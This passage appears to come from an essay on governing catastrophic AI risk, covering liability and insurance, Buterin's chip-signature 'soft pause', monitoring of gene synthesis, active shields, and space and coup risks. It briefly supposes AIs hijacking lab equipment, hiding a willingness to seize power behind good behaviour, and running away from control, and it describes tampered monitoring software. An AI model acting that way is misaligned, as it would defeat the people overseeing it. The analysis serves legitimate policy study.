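| Who pays | What liability should encourage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | AI that stays under a person's control | Some are poor or anonymous |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Care by a company with money and influence over safety | An open-source model may not have one |
| Developers | Care in building the model | Others can modify an open-source model |
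| Owners of equipment that an AI takes over | Secure computers and laboratories | They are victims too |

Buterin thinks liability gives users the best incentives, because they decide what the AI does. A user who pays for the AI's mistakes will want a tool that follows instructions rather than an agent that pursues its own plans. He also fears that companies facing liability would protect themselves by closing their source code, checking customers' identities or refusing to serve whole regions. Placing liability close to the final use makes these responses less likely.

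He accepts that many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but he thinks critics exaggerate the problem. The average customer of an AI company has money, so the company would want to sell products that do not expose customers to large claims. He would also make deployers or developers liable, so that someone with enough resources has a reason to be careful. His principle is a kind of tax on control, in which people may build things they do not control but must use part of any control they keep for society's purposes.

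Making equipment owners liable is his least familiar suggestion. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of hijacking a laboratory's DNA synthesizer, which would cost the laboratory $1 million and everyone else $500 million. Security that prevents this costs $200,000 a year. The laboratory's own expected loss is only $1,000 a year, so it will not buy the security. Making it liable for everyone else's losses raises its expected loss to $501,000 a year, which makes the security worth buying.

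Liability for owners would therefore fund the kind of defenses d/acc needs. But it could be harsh on a small hospital when a very capable AI takes over its old machines, especially if no affordable protection would have worked. A negligence rule might suit owners better, because a hospital that had installed the available fixes would not have to pay.

Several of these parties may share responsibility for the same disaster. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that most American states let a victim collect the full damages from any one of them. That party can then sue the others for their shares. This helps the victim when at least one party is rich, but not when the damage exceeds the parties' combined assets.

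### When the damage exceeds what the actor can pay

The laboratory with only $20 million in the first table does best by spending nothing on precautions. It is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of damages deters it too little. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such an actor takes too little care and may also take up an activity it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

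The gap is enormous for catastrophes. Suppose a company is considering an act with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. (At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that is a million deaths.) The expected cost to society is

$10 trillion / 10,000 = $1 billion.

If the company is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected penalty is

$50 billion / 10,000 = $5 million.

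The company faces half of 1 percent of the expected cost. A $100 million safety measure that halved the risk would save society an expected $500 million but save the company only $2.5 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. A profit of $6 million would be enough to make the act worthwhile for the company.

A negligence rule can do better than strict liability when the actor is only somewhat short of money. If the laboratory in the first table had $70 million, strict liability would lead it to spend $2 million on precautions. Under negligence it would spend the full $5 million, because that would free it from liability. With only $20 million, it would spend nothing under either rule.

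Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983 working paper, published as an article in 1984) identifies three other factors in choosing between liability and regulation. The first is whether the injurer will face a lawsuit. If victims can identify the injurer in only a quarter of cases, courts can restore the incentive to take care by awarding four times the harm. This makes the injurer's inability to pay a bigger problem, since a $10 trillion disaster would then require $40 trillion in damages. Germs are a hard case because investigators may never learn which laboratory released one.

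Liability works well only when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does. Weil thinks AI companies have most of the expertise, so he wants them to work out how to be safe. But a company that wrongly believes the risk is 1 in 10 million will take precautions suited to that belief, however much it would have to pay if it caused harm.

Finally, liability and regulation differ in administrative cost. By some estimates, the American liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar it delivers to victims. But it costs little when nobody is harmed, whereas a regulator has to inspect everyone.

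*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying. Legal scholars disagree about which should lead in AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability should lead because it directly addresses the risk developers impose on other people. Developers are most likely to be judgment-proof, or unable to pay full damages, in the catastrophes that worry both sides, so Weil's position depends heavily on whether that problem can be fixed.

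### Why a limit can beat a price

A price can also fail when everyone is able to pay it. Suppose a lake can absorb 100 tons of waste a year, but slightly more kills all the fish. A regulator charges $50 a ton, expecting a factory to discharge 100 tons. If cleaning the waste costs more than the regulator thought, the factory may discharge 120 tons and pay the charge. A fixed limit of 100 tons would have saved the fish.

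Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when this happens. Let d be how quickly the damage from one more ton rises as waste increases, c how quickly the cost of removing one more ton rises as the factory cleans up more, and v the regulator's uncertainty about that cost, measured as a variance. The advantage of a price over a limit is then approximately

v × (c − d) / (2c²).

A price is better than a limit if c is larger than d, and worse if d is larger. With v and c both equal to 1, the result is −1.5 if d is 4 and about +0.4 if d is 0.25. Weitzman gives the level of defense that just neutralizes an opponent's offense as an example of a sharp threshold. He also mentions an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where it would be foolish to name a price and hope that enough arrive.

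In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) reply that this result depends on charging the same price for every ton. The regulator could instead charge $50 a ton up to 100 tons and the value of the whole lake for going over. They point out that a fixed limit is equivalent to charging nothing below the limit and a prohibitive amount above it. In their view, uncertainty about the damage doesn't favor a limit either, because the regulator can charge for the damage it expects. Weitzman had acknowledged that the price could vary with the number of tons, but assumed that such a schedule would be too complicated to use.

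Their reply supports liability more than it supports a flat tax, because damages automatically rise with the harm. But a company can't pay more than it has, so one worth $50 billion would lose the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one. Its liability therefore stops rising when the harm becomes catastrophic, and Weitzman's case for a fixed limit is strong again at that point.

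### Compulsory insurance

The most obvious fix is to require dangerous actors to insure against the full harm they could cause. Those who are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay the damages they would owe, will not do so voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 claim, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Mandatory full cover makes actors pay the whole expected cost of the harm in advance, through the premium.

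An insurer that can check precautions will charge a safer laboratory less, which gives laboratories a reason to take more care. If the insurer can't check them, the premium stays the same whatever the laboratory does, and the laboratory has less reason to take care than if it were uninsured, because its own assets are no longer at risk. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear power company, whose safety equipment is easier for an insurer to check than the quality of its staff training.

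The other difficulty is that limited cover is available. Weil believed in 2024 that policies rarely exceeded about $10 billion. The table shows the effect of a compulsory policy in the example of the $50 billion company, assuming that insurers charge premiums equal to the expected loss.

| Compulsory cover | Premium plus the company's own expected loss | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
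| None | $5 million | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | $6 million | 0.6% |
| $1 trillion | $105 million | 10.5% |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | 100% |

A $10 billion policy would hardly change the company's incentives, but a law requiring $10 trillion of cover would amount to a ban, because nobody would sell it. Insurance has been hard to get even for much smaller risks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how uncertainty about American liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines and airplanes, among others, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to find it at all.

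Insurers might still reduce risk in ways the table misses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the leading AI developers to form a single specialized insurer, preferably one they own jointly. The requirement would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he writes that it did not fund the research.

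*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on the precedent of nuclear power to propose that AI developers alone should be liable for catastrophes, regardless of fault and up to a cap. The cap and the single liable party keep the risk insurable, but they would also remove the incentive that Buterin wants to give users and equipment owners.

### Damages for near misses

Another answer, from Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is for courts to award damages after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse, since nobody can collect damages after a great enough catastrophe. If an AI system causes modest harm in a way that suggests its developer also risked a million deaths, the developer would pay for that harm and, as punitive damages, for its share of the larger risk.

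In the worked example, the act has an expected harm of $1 billion and the company is worth $50 billion. If one such act in ten leads to a smaller accident that ends up in court, punitive damages of $10 billion each time would make the company pay for the full expected harm. If only one in 100 does, the damages have to be $100 billion, twice what the company is worth. Punitive damages can therefore cover the full expected harm only if at least one act in 50 leads to such an accident. A small chance of extinction makes this much harder, because at $10 million a life, even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people adds $80 billion to the expected harm.

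Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that some dangers may give no warning. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could train an AI to avoid embarrassing mistakes while leaving it just as willing to seize power when it could succeed. In the LessWrong discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes awarding large punitive damages only where the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. This is sensible, but it would require courts to judge a technical question on which AI researchers disagree.

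Courts would also have to change the law. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that the awards would be erratic and that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good precautions. Weil replies that juries need not be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. This may hold on average over many trials, but few cases reach a jury, and a company might face only one or two near misses in its lifetime.

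Trout would rather charge developers in advance, through a government fee for each large training run based on a survey of experts' estimates of the risk. The company in the example could pay a $1 billion fee even though it could never pay $10 trillion. But the fee depends on the estimate. If the experts put the chance of disaster at 1 in a million, the fee falls to $10 million, and if they put it at 1 in 100, it rises to $100 billion and the company has to stop. The scheme also still needs a prohibition, because someone would have to prevent training runs by developers who had not paid.

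### The law in the European Union and the United States

European law moved part of the way toward strict liability in 2026. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury and some damage to property or data without proving that the maker was careless, though they generally have to show that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, and it does not require developers to buy insurance. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal to make it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules.

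Liability for AI accidents in the United States depends mostly on each state's general law. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for taking insufficient care. SB 53, a narrower California law from 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the $1 billion expected cost in the example. When Weil presented his framework at Harvard College (2026) in February, its main elements were still proposals: strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

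Neither the directive nor SB 53 makes developers pay for near misses. Both also apply only within their own jurisdictions. A developer that finds the rules too costly can move, and victims may struggle to collect from a foreign company that owns little in their country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments.

### Governments and militaries

Buterin concedes that liability does not reach militaries, which worry him most, or anyone else above the law. Governments often have legal immunity, and waiving it might not help much. Weil notes that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones, and taxpayers would pay the damages. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would have much less effect on them too.

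Foreign governments are even harder to deter through liability, because no court can make a rival power pay damages for a weapon it is determined to build. Buterin's fallback, a "soft pause" that temporarily cuts the world's computing capacity, would not depend on the threat of lawsuits.

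## The prohibitions that each proposal keeps

Buterin and Drexler would each still use force against a few acts, and their proposals also depend on stopping several others that they don't list. Drexler's missile agreement, for example, depends on a ban on secretly building more missiles. Authors usually say who would enforce the prohibitions they propose explicitly, but readers have to work out who would enforce the implied ones and for how long.

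### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin would turn to a soft pause only if legal liability proved too weak. It would cut the world's available AI computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, for example when an AI close to superintelligence started doing things that risked a catastrophe. One way to prepare would be to make owners register their AI hardware and to verify where it is. *d/acc* also sketches a more automatic version:

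- Manufacturers build a secure component into every industrial AI chip, but not into consumer devices.
- Three major international bodies each issue a digital signature once a week. At least one of them has no ties to any military.
- A chip that receives all three signatures runs for another week. A chip that is missing any of them stops.
- The signatures are the same for every chip, so nobody can keep one user's chips running without keeping everyone's running.

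The last rule is Buterin's answer to military exemptions. A law ordering data centers to shut down can exempt the army, but a chip that checks only for a universal signature works the same way in every data center. The chips could also require proof that the signatures are on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. This requirement would make it harder to pass signatures secretly to a favored user.

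Buterin expects the scheme to do little harm to developers until someone uses it. He also thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

Because the chips need all three signatures, any one body can stop them, which also makes accidents more likely. Suppose each body fails to sign in one week out of 1,000 because of a technical fault or an internal dispute. The chips need 156 signatures a year, so the chance of at least one unintended stop in a year is

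1 − 0.999^156 ≈ 14 percent.

Requiring only two of the three signatures would almost remove this risk, but then no single body could stop anything if it saw danger. A body with a veto could also use it for extortion.

A pause would slow defenders too, since the AI that finds software flaws or designs vaccines may need the same chips. Buterin argues that a 10- to 100-fold cut in computing power could decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway AI. This is plausible if the runaway AI depends on large data centers, but less so if it can manage with the 1 to 10 percent of computing power that the pause would leave.

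The scheme would also take years to become effective, because chips already in use don't have the secure component. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the component, half of the stock would have it after one year, 90 percent after about 3.3 years, and 99 percent after about 6.6. Buterin expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, which is why he calls the pause a stopgap. On these numbers, laptops would catch up with today's supercomputers before the pause could reach its upper target.

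He thinks even a short delay is valuable because a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. The ratio is rhetorical, but Covid vaccines went from design to use in under a year, a process that more usually took a decade.

### Who would enforce a pause

Withholding signatures would stop only the chips that have the secure component, so the pause also needs prohibitions on making chips without it and on removing it. Governments would have to enforce these prohibitions against manufacturers and data center owners. Buterin suggests random inspections. But if a country made its own chips and refused to admit inspectors, the three bodies would have no power over it. Other governments would have to impose sanctions, use force or let it keep running its chips.

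In his July 2025 response to AI 2027, Buterin wrote that a treaty restricting the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. He added that many of the technologies that secure hardware against attack would also help to verify such a treaty, so work on defense would make it easier to enforce. He expects actors close to the military to push hard for an exemption, which he thinks might increase the danger because AI progress would then continue only in military hands.

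No international body can yet switch off the world's AI chips. AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and its rivals need not join it. In the July letter, AI company employees called for a capacity to coordinate internationally. That is closer to Buterin's idea, but building such a capacity is a much earlier step than giving three international bodies a veto.

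### Making companies share their technology

While the soft pause deals with technology that is too dangerous to run, Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of power* deals with technology that gives its owner too much power. Large organizations have always had advantages of scale, but the spread of ideas and skilled workers to their rivals used to limit their lead. Buterin worries that this happens less now that a company can let customers use a product without giving them any control over it.

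Buterin's remedy is mandatory diffusion, or rules that make companies share technology or prevent them from locking it up. One existing example is the European Union's requirement that phones use a standard charging port. Another is a ban on non-compete agreements, which lets employees take what they know to a rival. He also suggests a tax that would rise with how proprietary a product is and fall to zero for a company that shared its technology.

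Sharing technology, even after a delay, limits a leader's advantage over its rival. If the leader's technology doubles in power every year and the rival's doubles every two years, the leader is 32 times as powerful after ten years. If the rival instead receives all of the leader's technology with a one-year delay, the leader is never more than twice as powerful.

The tax discourages rather than prohibits, which might be enough to deter an ordinary company. But a company that expected to dominate the world economy would gladly pay it. A government could stop that company only by compelling it to share, so the argument implies a stricter rule than a tax.

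Forced sharing could also make other prohibitions harder to enforce. If companies had to share an AI that can design pathogens, they might put it within reach of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Buterin relies on d/acc's defenses to make wide sharing safe. Forced sharing therefore suits encryption, where defense is already strong, much better than biology.

### Drexler's monitoring of gene synthesis

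Drexler's most sweeping prohibition, in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, is the monitoring of gene synthesis everywhere. He uses it to illustrate the truism that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", even a pandemic that nobody could stop once it began.

The words "properly positioned" make the claim hard to refute. If an AI failed to prevent a pandemic, its defenders could always reply that it had been in the wrong place. To prevent this pandemic, the AI would need access to every machine that can make DNA, including those in private houses and secret military laboratories, and a way to stop each machine or its owner.

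Drexler gives the example while discussing defense, but it describes an enforced ban. Like Bostrom's police, the monitoring AI is an enforcer, because it acts against a synthesizer owner who has not yet hurt anyone. It would be much less intrusive than a freedom tag, because it would watch machines instead of people, and most people never use a DNA synthesizer.

How harsh the ban would be depends on what happens when the AI flags something suspicious. Suppose laboratories run 10 million synthesis jobs a year, ten of which would produce a pandemic organism. If the AI catches 99.9 percent of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000, it will raise about 10,000 alarms a year, of which only about ten will be real. Biologists would probably accept this if each alarm held up the job until an expert had looked at it. If armed police responded to every alarm, they would carry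 out about 10,000 raids a year on laboratories that had done nothing wrong.

This AI would miss a dangerous job about once a century. If it caught only 99 percent of dangerous jobs, it would miss one about every ten years. Since a single miss could kill billions, its operators would be under constant pressure to make it more sensitive and accept more false alarms.

Drexler responds to the worry about dystopia by arguing that it has many other potential sources, and that any realistic way of governing transparency and the exercise of power will need advanced AI. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks rejecting this one system would prevent dystopia. But it leaves open who would make sure that an AI able to thwart anything intervened only against pandemics, and not against strikes or elections.

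He doesn't say how long the monitoring would last. His argument implies that it would be needed for as long as people could create an unstoppable pandemic, so better vaccines and cleaner air might eventually make it unnecessary. A ban on making mirror life might have to last longer.

### Active shields

*Gaming the Future* discusses in more detail how to control a system like this. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's online version of the book, begins by warning that cheap technology may let a few people kill everyone, but that a world government strong enough to prevent this would be a single point of failure. If that government made a fatal mistake or fell into the wrong hands, nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

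The chapter develops the "active shield", an idea from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). An active shield is a network of sensors and machines that detects attacks and stops them by force. In the book's version, the sensors collect encrypted data, and software reveals information to people only when it meets criteria that everyone agreed on beforehand. A bomb-sniffing dog similarly reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about a bag's contents. If the software detects a forbidden activity, machines intervene.

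To prevent abuse, several independent parties would each run part of the shield and watch one another. If one misused its part, the rest would combine to shut that part down, which works only if together they are stronger. A rogue country would face four times its own strength if five countries each ran a fifth of the shield, but the others could not stop a country that ran 60 percent. The design therefore implies a limit on how much force any one member may have.

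The paper acknowledges that the members could see if one of them attacked somebody, but might not notice if it secretly read private data. Monitoring molecular technology might also have to extend into people's homes, because a substantial number of weapons could be made in a small building.

Past experience is also discouraging. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, developed a prototype called ThinThread that would decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to serious crime. The agency canceled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

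A country that feared a rival would deploy its shield first might attack to prevent this, and the authors have no simple answer to that problem. They admit to a "great fear" that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover. They would prefer to avoid surveillance and automated enforcement on this scale, and they propose the shield in case nobody can prevent either.

At one point they suggest that if 99 percent of people keep to voluntary safety controls, the rest of civilization can deal with the 1 percent who don't (about 80 million people worldwide). That may be true of most technologies, but it is hard to reconcile with their warning that a few people may be able to kill everyone.

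### Why plenty does not prevent a race in space

Abundance discourages people from seizing wealth mainly by giving them more to lose if someone resists and the attempt fails. That deterrent is weaker for an unclaimed asteroid because nobody is there to resist. A company that arrives second loses little more than the cost of the trip, so even a modest gain may be worth the attempt.

Starting early could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two parties send out self-replicating machines that use local materials and double in number every year. If one party starts three years earlier, it will always have eight times as many machines. If each party keeps what its machines reach, the early party gets 89 percent of everything. The late party may still become very rich, but its neighbor will have eight times its resources. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, because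 the resources they are dividing also affect who would win a later war.

The Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of the book's online version, warns that those who can may soon race to consume the universe. The prospect alone could lead someone to attack potential competitors first. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), an updated version of the book, also mentions a possible winner-takes-all race to expand.

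Drexler wrote in 1986 that the asteroids could provide enough material to build a thousand times Earth's land area, and that the sun emits a billion times the power that reaches Earth. At the time, humanity used less than a ten-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight.

Even so, Drexler argued that exponential growth would run out of resources in one or two thousand years. If settlers spread in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they reach grows with the cube of time, so ten times as long gives them 1,000 times the volume. A population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow that. If energy use started at a ten-thousandth of the sunlight striking Earth and grew by 3.5 percent a year, it would equal the sun's entire output after about 870 years. Someone who plans that far ahead has a reason to claim resources long before needing them.

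### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from claiming any part of space, including the moon and planets, as their territory, by occupation or any other means. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the moon and other celestial bodies. It also requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space.

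The treaty does not clearly settle whether someone who mines an asteroid owns the material. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement would instead treat such resources as the common heritage of mankind, but none of the leading space powers has ratified it.

Under the American interpretation of the treaty, a company could perhaps dismantle an entire asteroid without claiming territory, even though this would leave nothing for anyone else. The treaty also has no enforcer of its own, and a country can leave it with one year's notice. In the example of the self-copying machines, a country can double its holdings within that year.

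### Delaying and dividing the claims

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, to avoid events that could force civilization onto one path too early. Delaying these decisions implies a prohibition, because unless someone stopped people from taking space resources in the meantime, whoever moved fastest would decide for everyone.

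The rules could cover launches into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system or resources beyond it. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that they might take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy has grown to 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments may find this easier to accept, since they would give up nothing now. But the space economy would then need fewer than seven doublings to match Earth's. If it doubled every year, governments would have less than seven years to put the rules into practice. If it doubled every month, they would have less than seven months, so they would need to agree on the details beforehand.

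Eventually, someone has to decide who gets what. The simplest division would give everyone alive an equal share that they could sell. By Drexler's figures, an eight-billionth of the sun's output is about an eighth of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, or more than 1,000 times the energy all of humanity used when he wrote. Almost everyone would be far better off than now, which is what a Paretotopian outcome requires.

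Equal shares would still require deciding who gets one. If every new person received a share, a group could gain resources by having more children. If AIs received shares too, their owners could gain far more by copying them. Fixing the list of recipients on a certain date would prevent this but would leave later generations dependent on what others gave or sold them.

*Gaming the Future* leaves the division of space to negotiation. Its chapter *Iterate the Game* includes a property rights regime among the structures needed for voluntary cooperation, but finds no single unambiguous way to extend it to space. This is partly because a deal is voluntary if both sides are free to keep what is theirs, so people have to agree on who owns an asteroid before they can tell whether anyone has taken it by force. The chapter instead offers the practical test that future generations should expect to gain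 more by using the arrangement than by trying to overthrow it.

### Seizing political power

Wealth, prices and defenses all offer weak protection against a person who tries to seize a government, because power over others remains scarce however rich everyone becomes, a successful usurper controls the courts that would impose any penalty, and the usurper may already command the machines meant to defend everyone else. Forethought therefore includes preventing autocracy after AGI (artificial general intelligence) among its ways of keeping civilization's options open.

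Coups have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials. The Foresight Institute chapter on physical threats describes the norm, strengthened by the Nuremberg trials, that people are responsible for refusing illegitimate orders. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6 percent, but rises to 77 percent if robots replace all but five officers.

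As a modest first step, the chapter proposes putting a recorder in every automated machine that can kill people. The footage would become public after an agreed delay, even if governments insisted on 20 years at first. Recording might discourage unlawful killings by people who expect to answer for them later, but footage that stays secret for 20 years would not stop a coup. The argument suggests a need for a stricter rule, enforced by someone other than the robots' commander, against deploying armed robots that would obey an order to overthrow the government.

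Buterin addresses the problem by spreading technology widely and keeping physical security under local control. Drexler says less about power within a country. Verified defense would keep one state from dominating another, but it would leave each government's control over its own people largely unchanged. That helps make his proposal acceptable to the Chinese Communist Party, among others, but it also means his agreement between states could not ban autocracy.

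### Nozick's framework for utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to keep the list of prohibitions short in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that no single society could be ideal for everyone because people differ so much. He imagined many communities that people could join or leave. A community could ban alcohol or private property among its own members, but it could not force its way of life on outsiders. A minimal state above the communities would protect people against force, theft and fraud, and enforce contracts.

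*Gaming the Future* closely resembles this framework because both rely on people's freedom to refuse or leave. Someone who dislikes living in a strict religious village can move to another one, but moving won't protect anyone from a pandemic that starts in a village with careless laboratories.

Nozick discussed such risks earlier in the book, where he asked why society should forbid any act if the person who commits it fully compensates the victims. Part of his answer was that some acts frighten people even when they know they would be compensated. The fear also spreads to people who never become victims and so are never compensated. He therefore accepted that society may prohibit some risky acts, but only if it compensates those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, people who stop someone with epilepsy from driving may owe that person help with other transport.

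This condition could make the proposals above expensive. A ban on certain kinds of gene synthesis might disadvantage a few hundred laboratories, but a soft pause would stop almost every industrial user of AI chips at once, including many who posed no danger.

Nozick also considered how people come to own things that nobody owned before. He asked whether an astronaut who cleared a plot on Mars would own the plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. Adapting a condition from John Locke, he held that taking something must not leave others worse off than if they had remained free to use it. Nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. A company could therefore take one asteroid among millions, but perhaps not all of them. If it did take them all, it might still satisfy the condition by giving everyone a small payment that left them slightly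 better off, because the condition does not guarantee people a fair share.

### Which prohibitions recur

The table lists the main prohibitions. "Stated" means the author proposes the prohibition, and "implied" means the author's plan would not work without it.

| Act | Who would forbid it | Why wealth, defense and price are not enough | Who enforces | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running most industrial AI chips in an emergency | *d/acc* (stated, if liability is too weak) | An AI might win before defenses are ready, and damages don't deter militaries | Three international bodies, through the chips | One or two years |
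| Breaking limits on the most advanced AI hardware | Buterin (stated) | The same | Governments that join the treaty (implied) | Until society is better prepared (implied) |
| Keeping decisive technology from everyone else | Buterin's *Balance of power* (stated) | The owner's wealth adds to its power, and it can afford a tax | Governments | Not specified |
| Making a pandemic organism | *Coercive Cooperation* (stated, if defenses fail); Foresight Institute (stated) | Some people want the deaths, and nobody could pay for them | Monitoring AI or an active shield | Until defenses are good enough (implied) |
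| Secretly exceeding agreed missile limits | Drexler (implied) | Cheating may pay, and defenses work only if numbers stay limited | Rival states, by inspecting and rearming | As long as the agreement lasts |
| Taking space resources before there are rules | Forethought (implied) | No owner is there to resist or sue | Governments (implied) | Temporary |
| Seizing political power | Forethought (stated as a goal) | Power stays scarce, and the winner controls the courts and defenses | Not settled | Permanent (implied) |
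| Force, theft and fraud | Nozick (stated) | Some people will always gain from them | A minimal state | Permanent |

Drexler and *Gaming the Future* propose using force to stop people from making weapons that could kill much of humanity. Buterin is a partial exception. He hopes that clean air and quick vaccines will defeat engineered germs, and he reserves his strongest measure for computing.

The other recurring aim is to keep any one company, state or AI from becoming strong enough to rule the rest. To prevent this, Buterin would spread technology, Drexler would have rivals inspect one another, and *Gaming the Future* would divide control of the shield. Nozick's minimal state offers the least protection against this danger, because it has a monopoly on force and no equal to restrain it.

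Every plan that relies on monitoring also has to forbid people from evading it, though the proposals seldom list this as a separate ban. Removing a component from a chip or covering a sensor in a laboratory does not hurt anyone directly, but the pause and the shield would both fail if people were free to do these things. Enforcement therefore extends beyond dangerous acts to anyone who handles the equipment it depends on.

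## Whether the list of prohibitions stays short

Together, the proposals forbid about eight kinds of act, most involving technologies that people can already imagine. The list could grow with new inventions or shrink with new defenses.

### How invention and defense set the length

The following model is an illustration and does not come from any of the proposals. Suppose that r dangerous techniques appear each year and that each needs a ban for T years, until people have deployed a defense against it. After the first T years, an old ban ends every time a new one begins, so the length of the list settles at

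N = r × T.

If a dangerous technique appears every two years and stays on the list for the ten years it takes to deploy a defense, the list holds 0.5 × 10 = 5 items. If AI makes invention ten times as fast but deployment only twice as fast, five techniques appear each year and each stays on the list for five years, so the list grows to 25 items. If deployment also became ten times as fast, the list would stay at 5. Faster invention therefore lengthens the list only if deployment speeds up by a smaller factor.

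Relying on defensive technology in place of bans may well fail, because AI can design a vaccine or a software patch much faster than people can test and deploy it. Project Glasswing's growing backlog of unfixed software flaws is an early example.

Some techniques may never meet a defense. If a fraction f of them are like this, their bans are permanent, and after t years the list holds

N = (1 − f) × r × T + f × r × t.

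| Techniques per year | Years until a defense | Share that never meet one | Items after 20 years | Items after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | None | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | None | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10% | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10% | 32.5 | 72.5 |

A longer list restricts people more and is also less safe, because any ban can fail. If each ban has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 5 percent with 5 bans, 22 percent with 25 and 52 percent with 72. A society could not live for long with 25 such bans if a single failure could kill billions.

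Some prohibitions restrict people more than others, so the length of a list does not show how restrictive it is. A ban on running most AI chips would affect far more people than a ban on one nerve agent. A list could therefore stay short while the monitoring used to enforce it spread to almost everybody.

### Ingredients, knowledge and gaps in monitoring

Stopping people from making a weapon usually means controlling its ingredients, many of which have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but it is also one chemical step from mustard gas. If banning each technique also requires controlling three ingredients or tools, a list of 5 entries grows to 20.

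Knowledge is harder to control because nobody can take it back once it has spread. A study of why one strain of flu spreads better than another could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Banning such studies might slow the defenders, which would increase T and keep the original ban in place longer.

Monitoring also has to reach nearly everyone to catch a person who looks for gaps. Suppose inspectors cover 99 percent of the places where someone could use a forbidden technique. They miss ten places if only 1,000 laboratories have the equipment, but 100,000 if 10 million homes have it. They would have to cover 99.9999 percent of those homes to miss only ten.

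Even complete monitoring coverage fails if someone tampers with the equipment. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 programming contest based on a nuclear disarmament agreement. Contestants had to write detector software that looked honest to expert judges but would let a country get credit for dismantling fake warheads. The winning program accepted an object that contained very little nuclear material. Inspectors who fear such tricks have a reason to demand more direct access.

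### When a laptop is enough

*d/acc* gives no data for Buterin's estimate that laptops are about five years behind supercomputers, and the estimate implies that costs fall very fast. For a $1,000 laptop to match a $100 million supercomputer after five years, the cost of the same capability would have to fall 100,000-fold, or tenfold every year. If the cost fell threefold every year, the laptop would take about ten and a half years to catch up.

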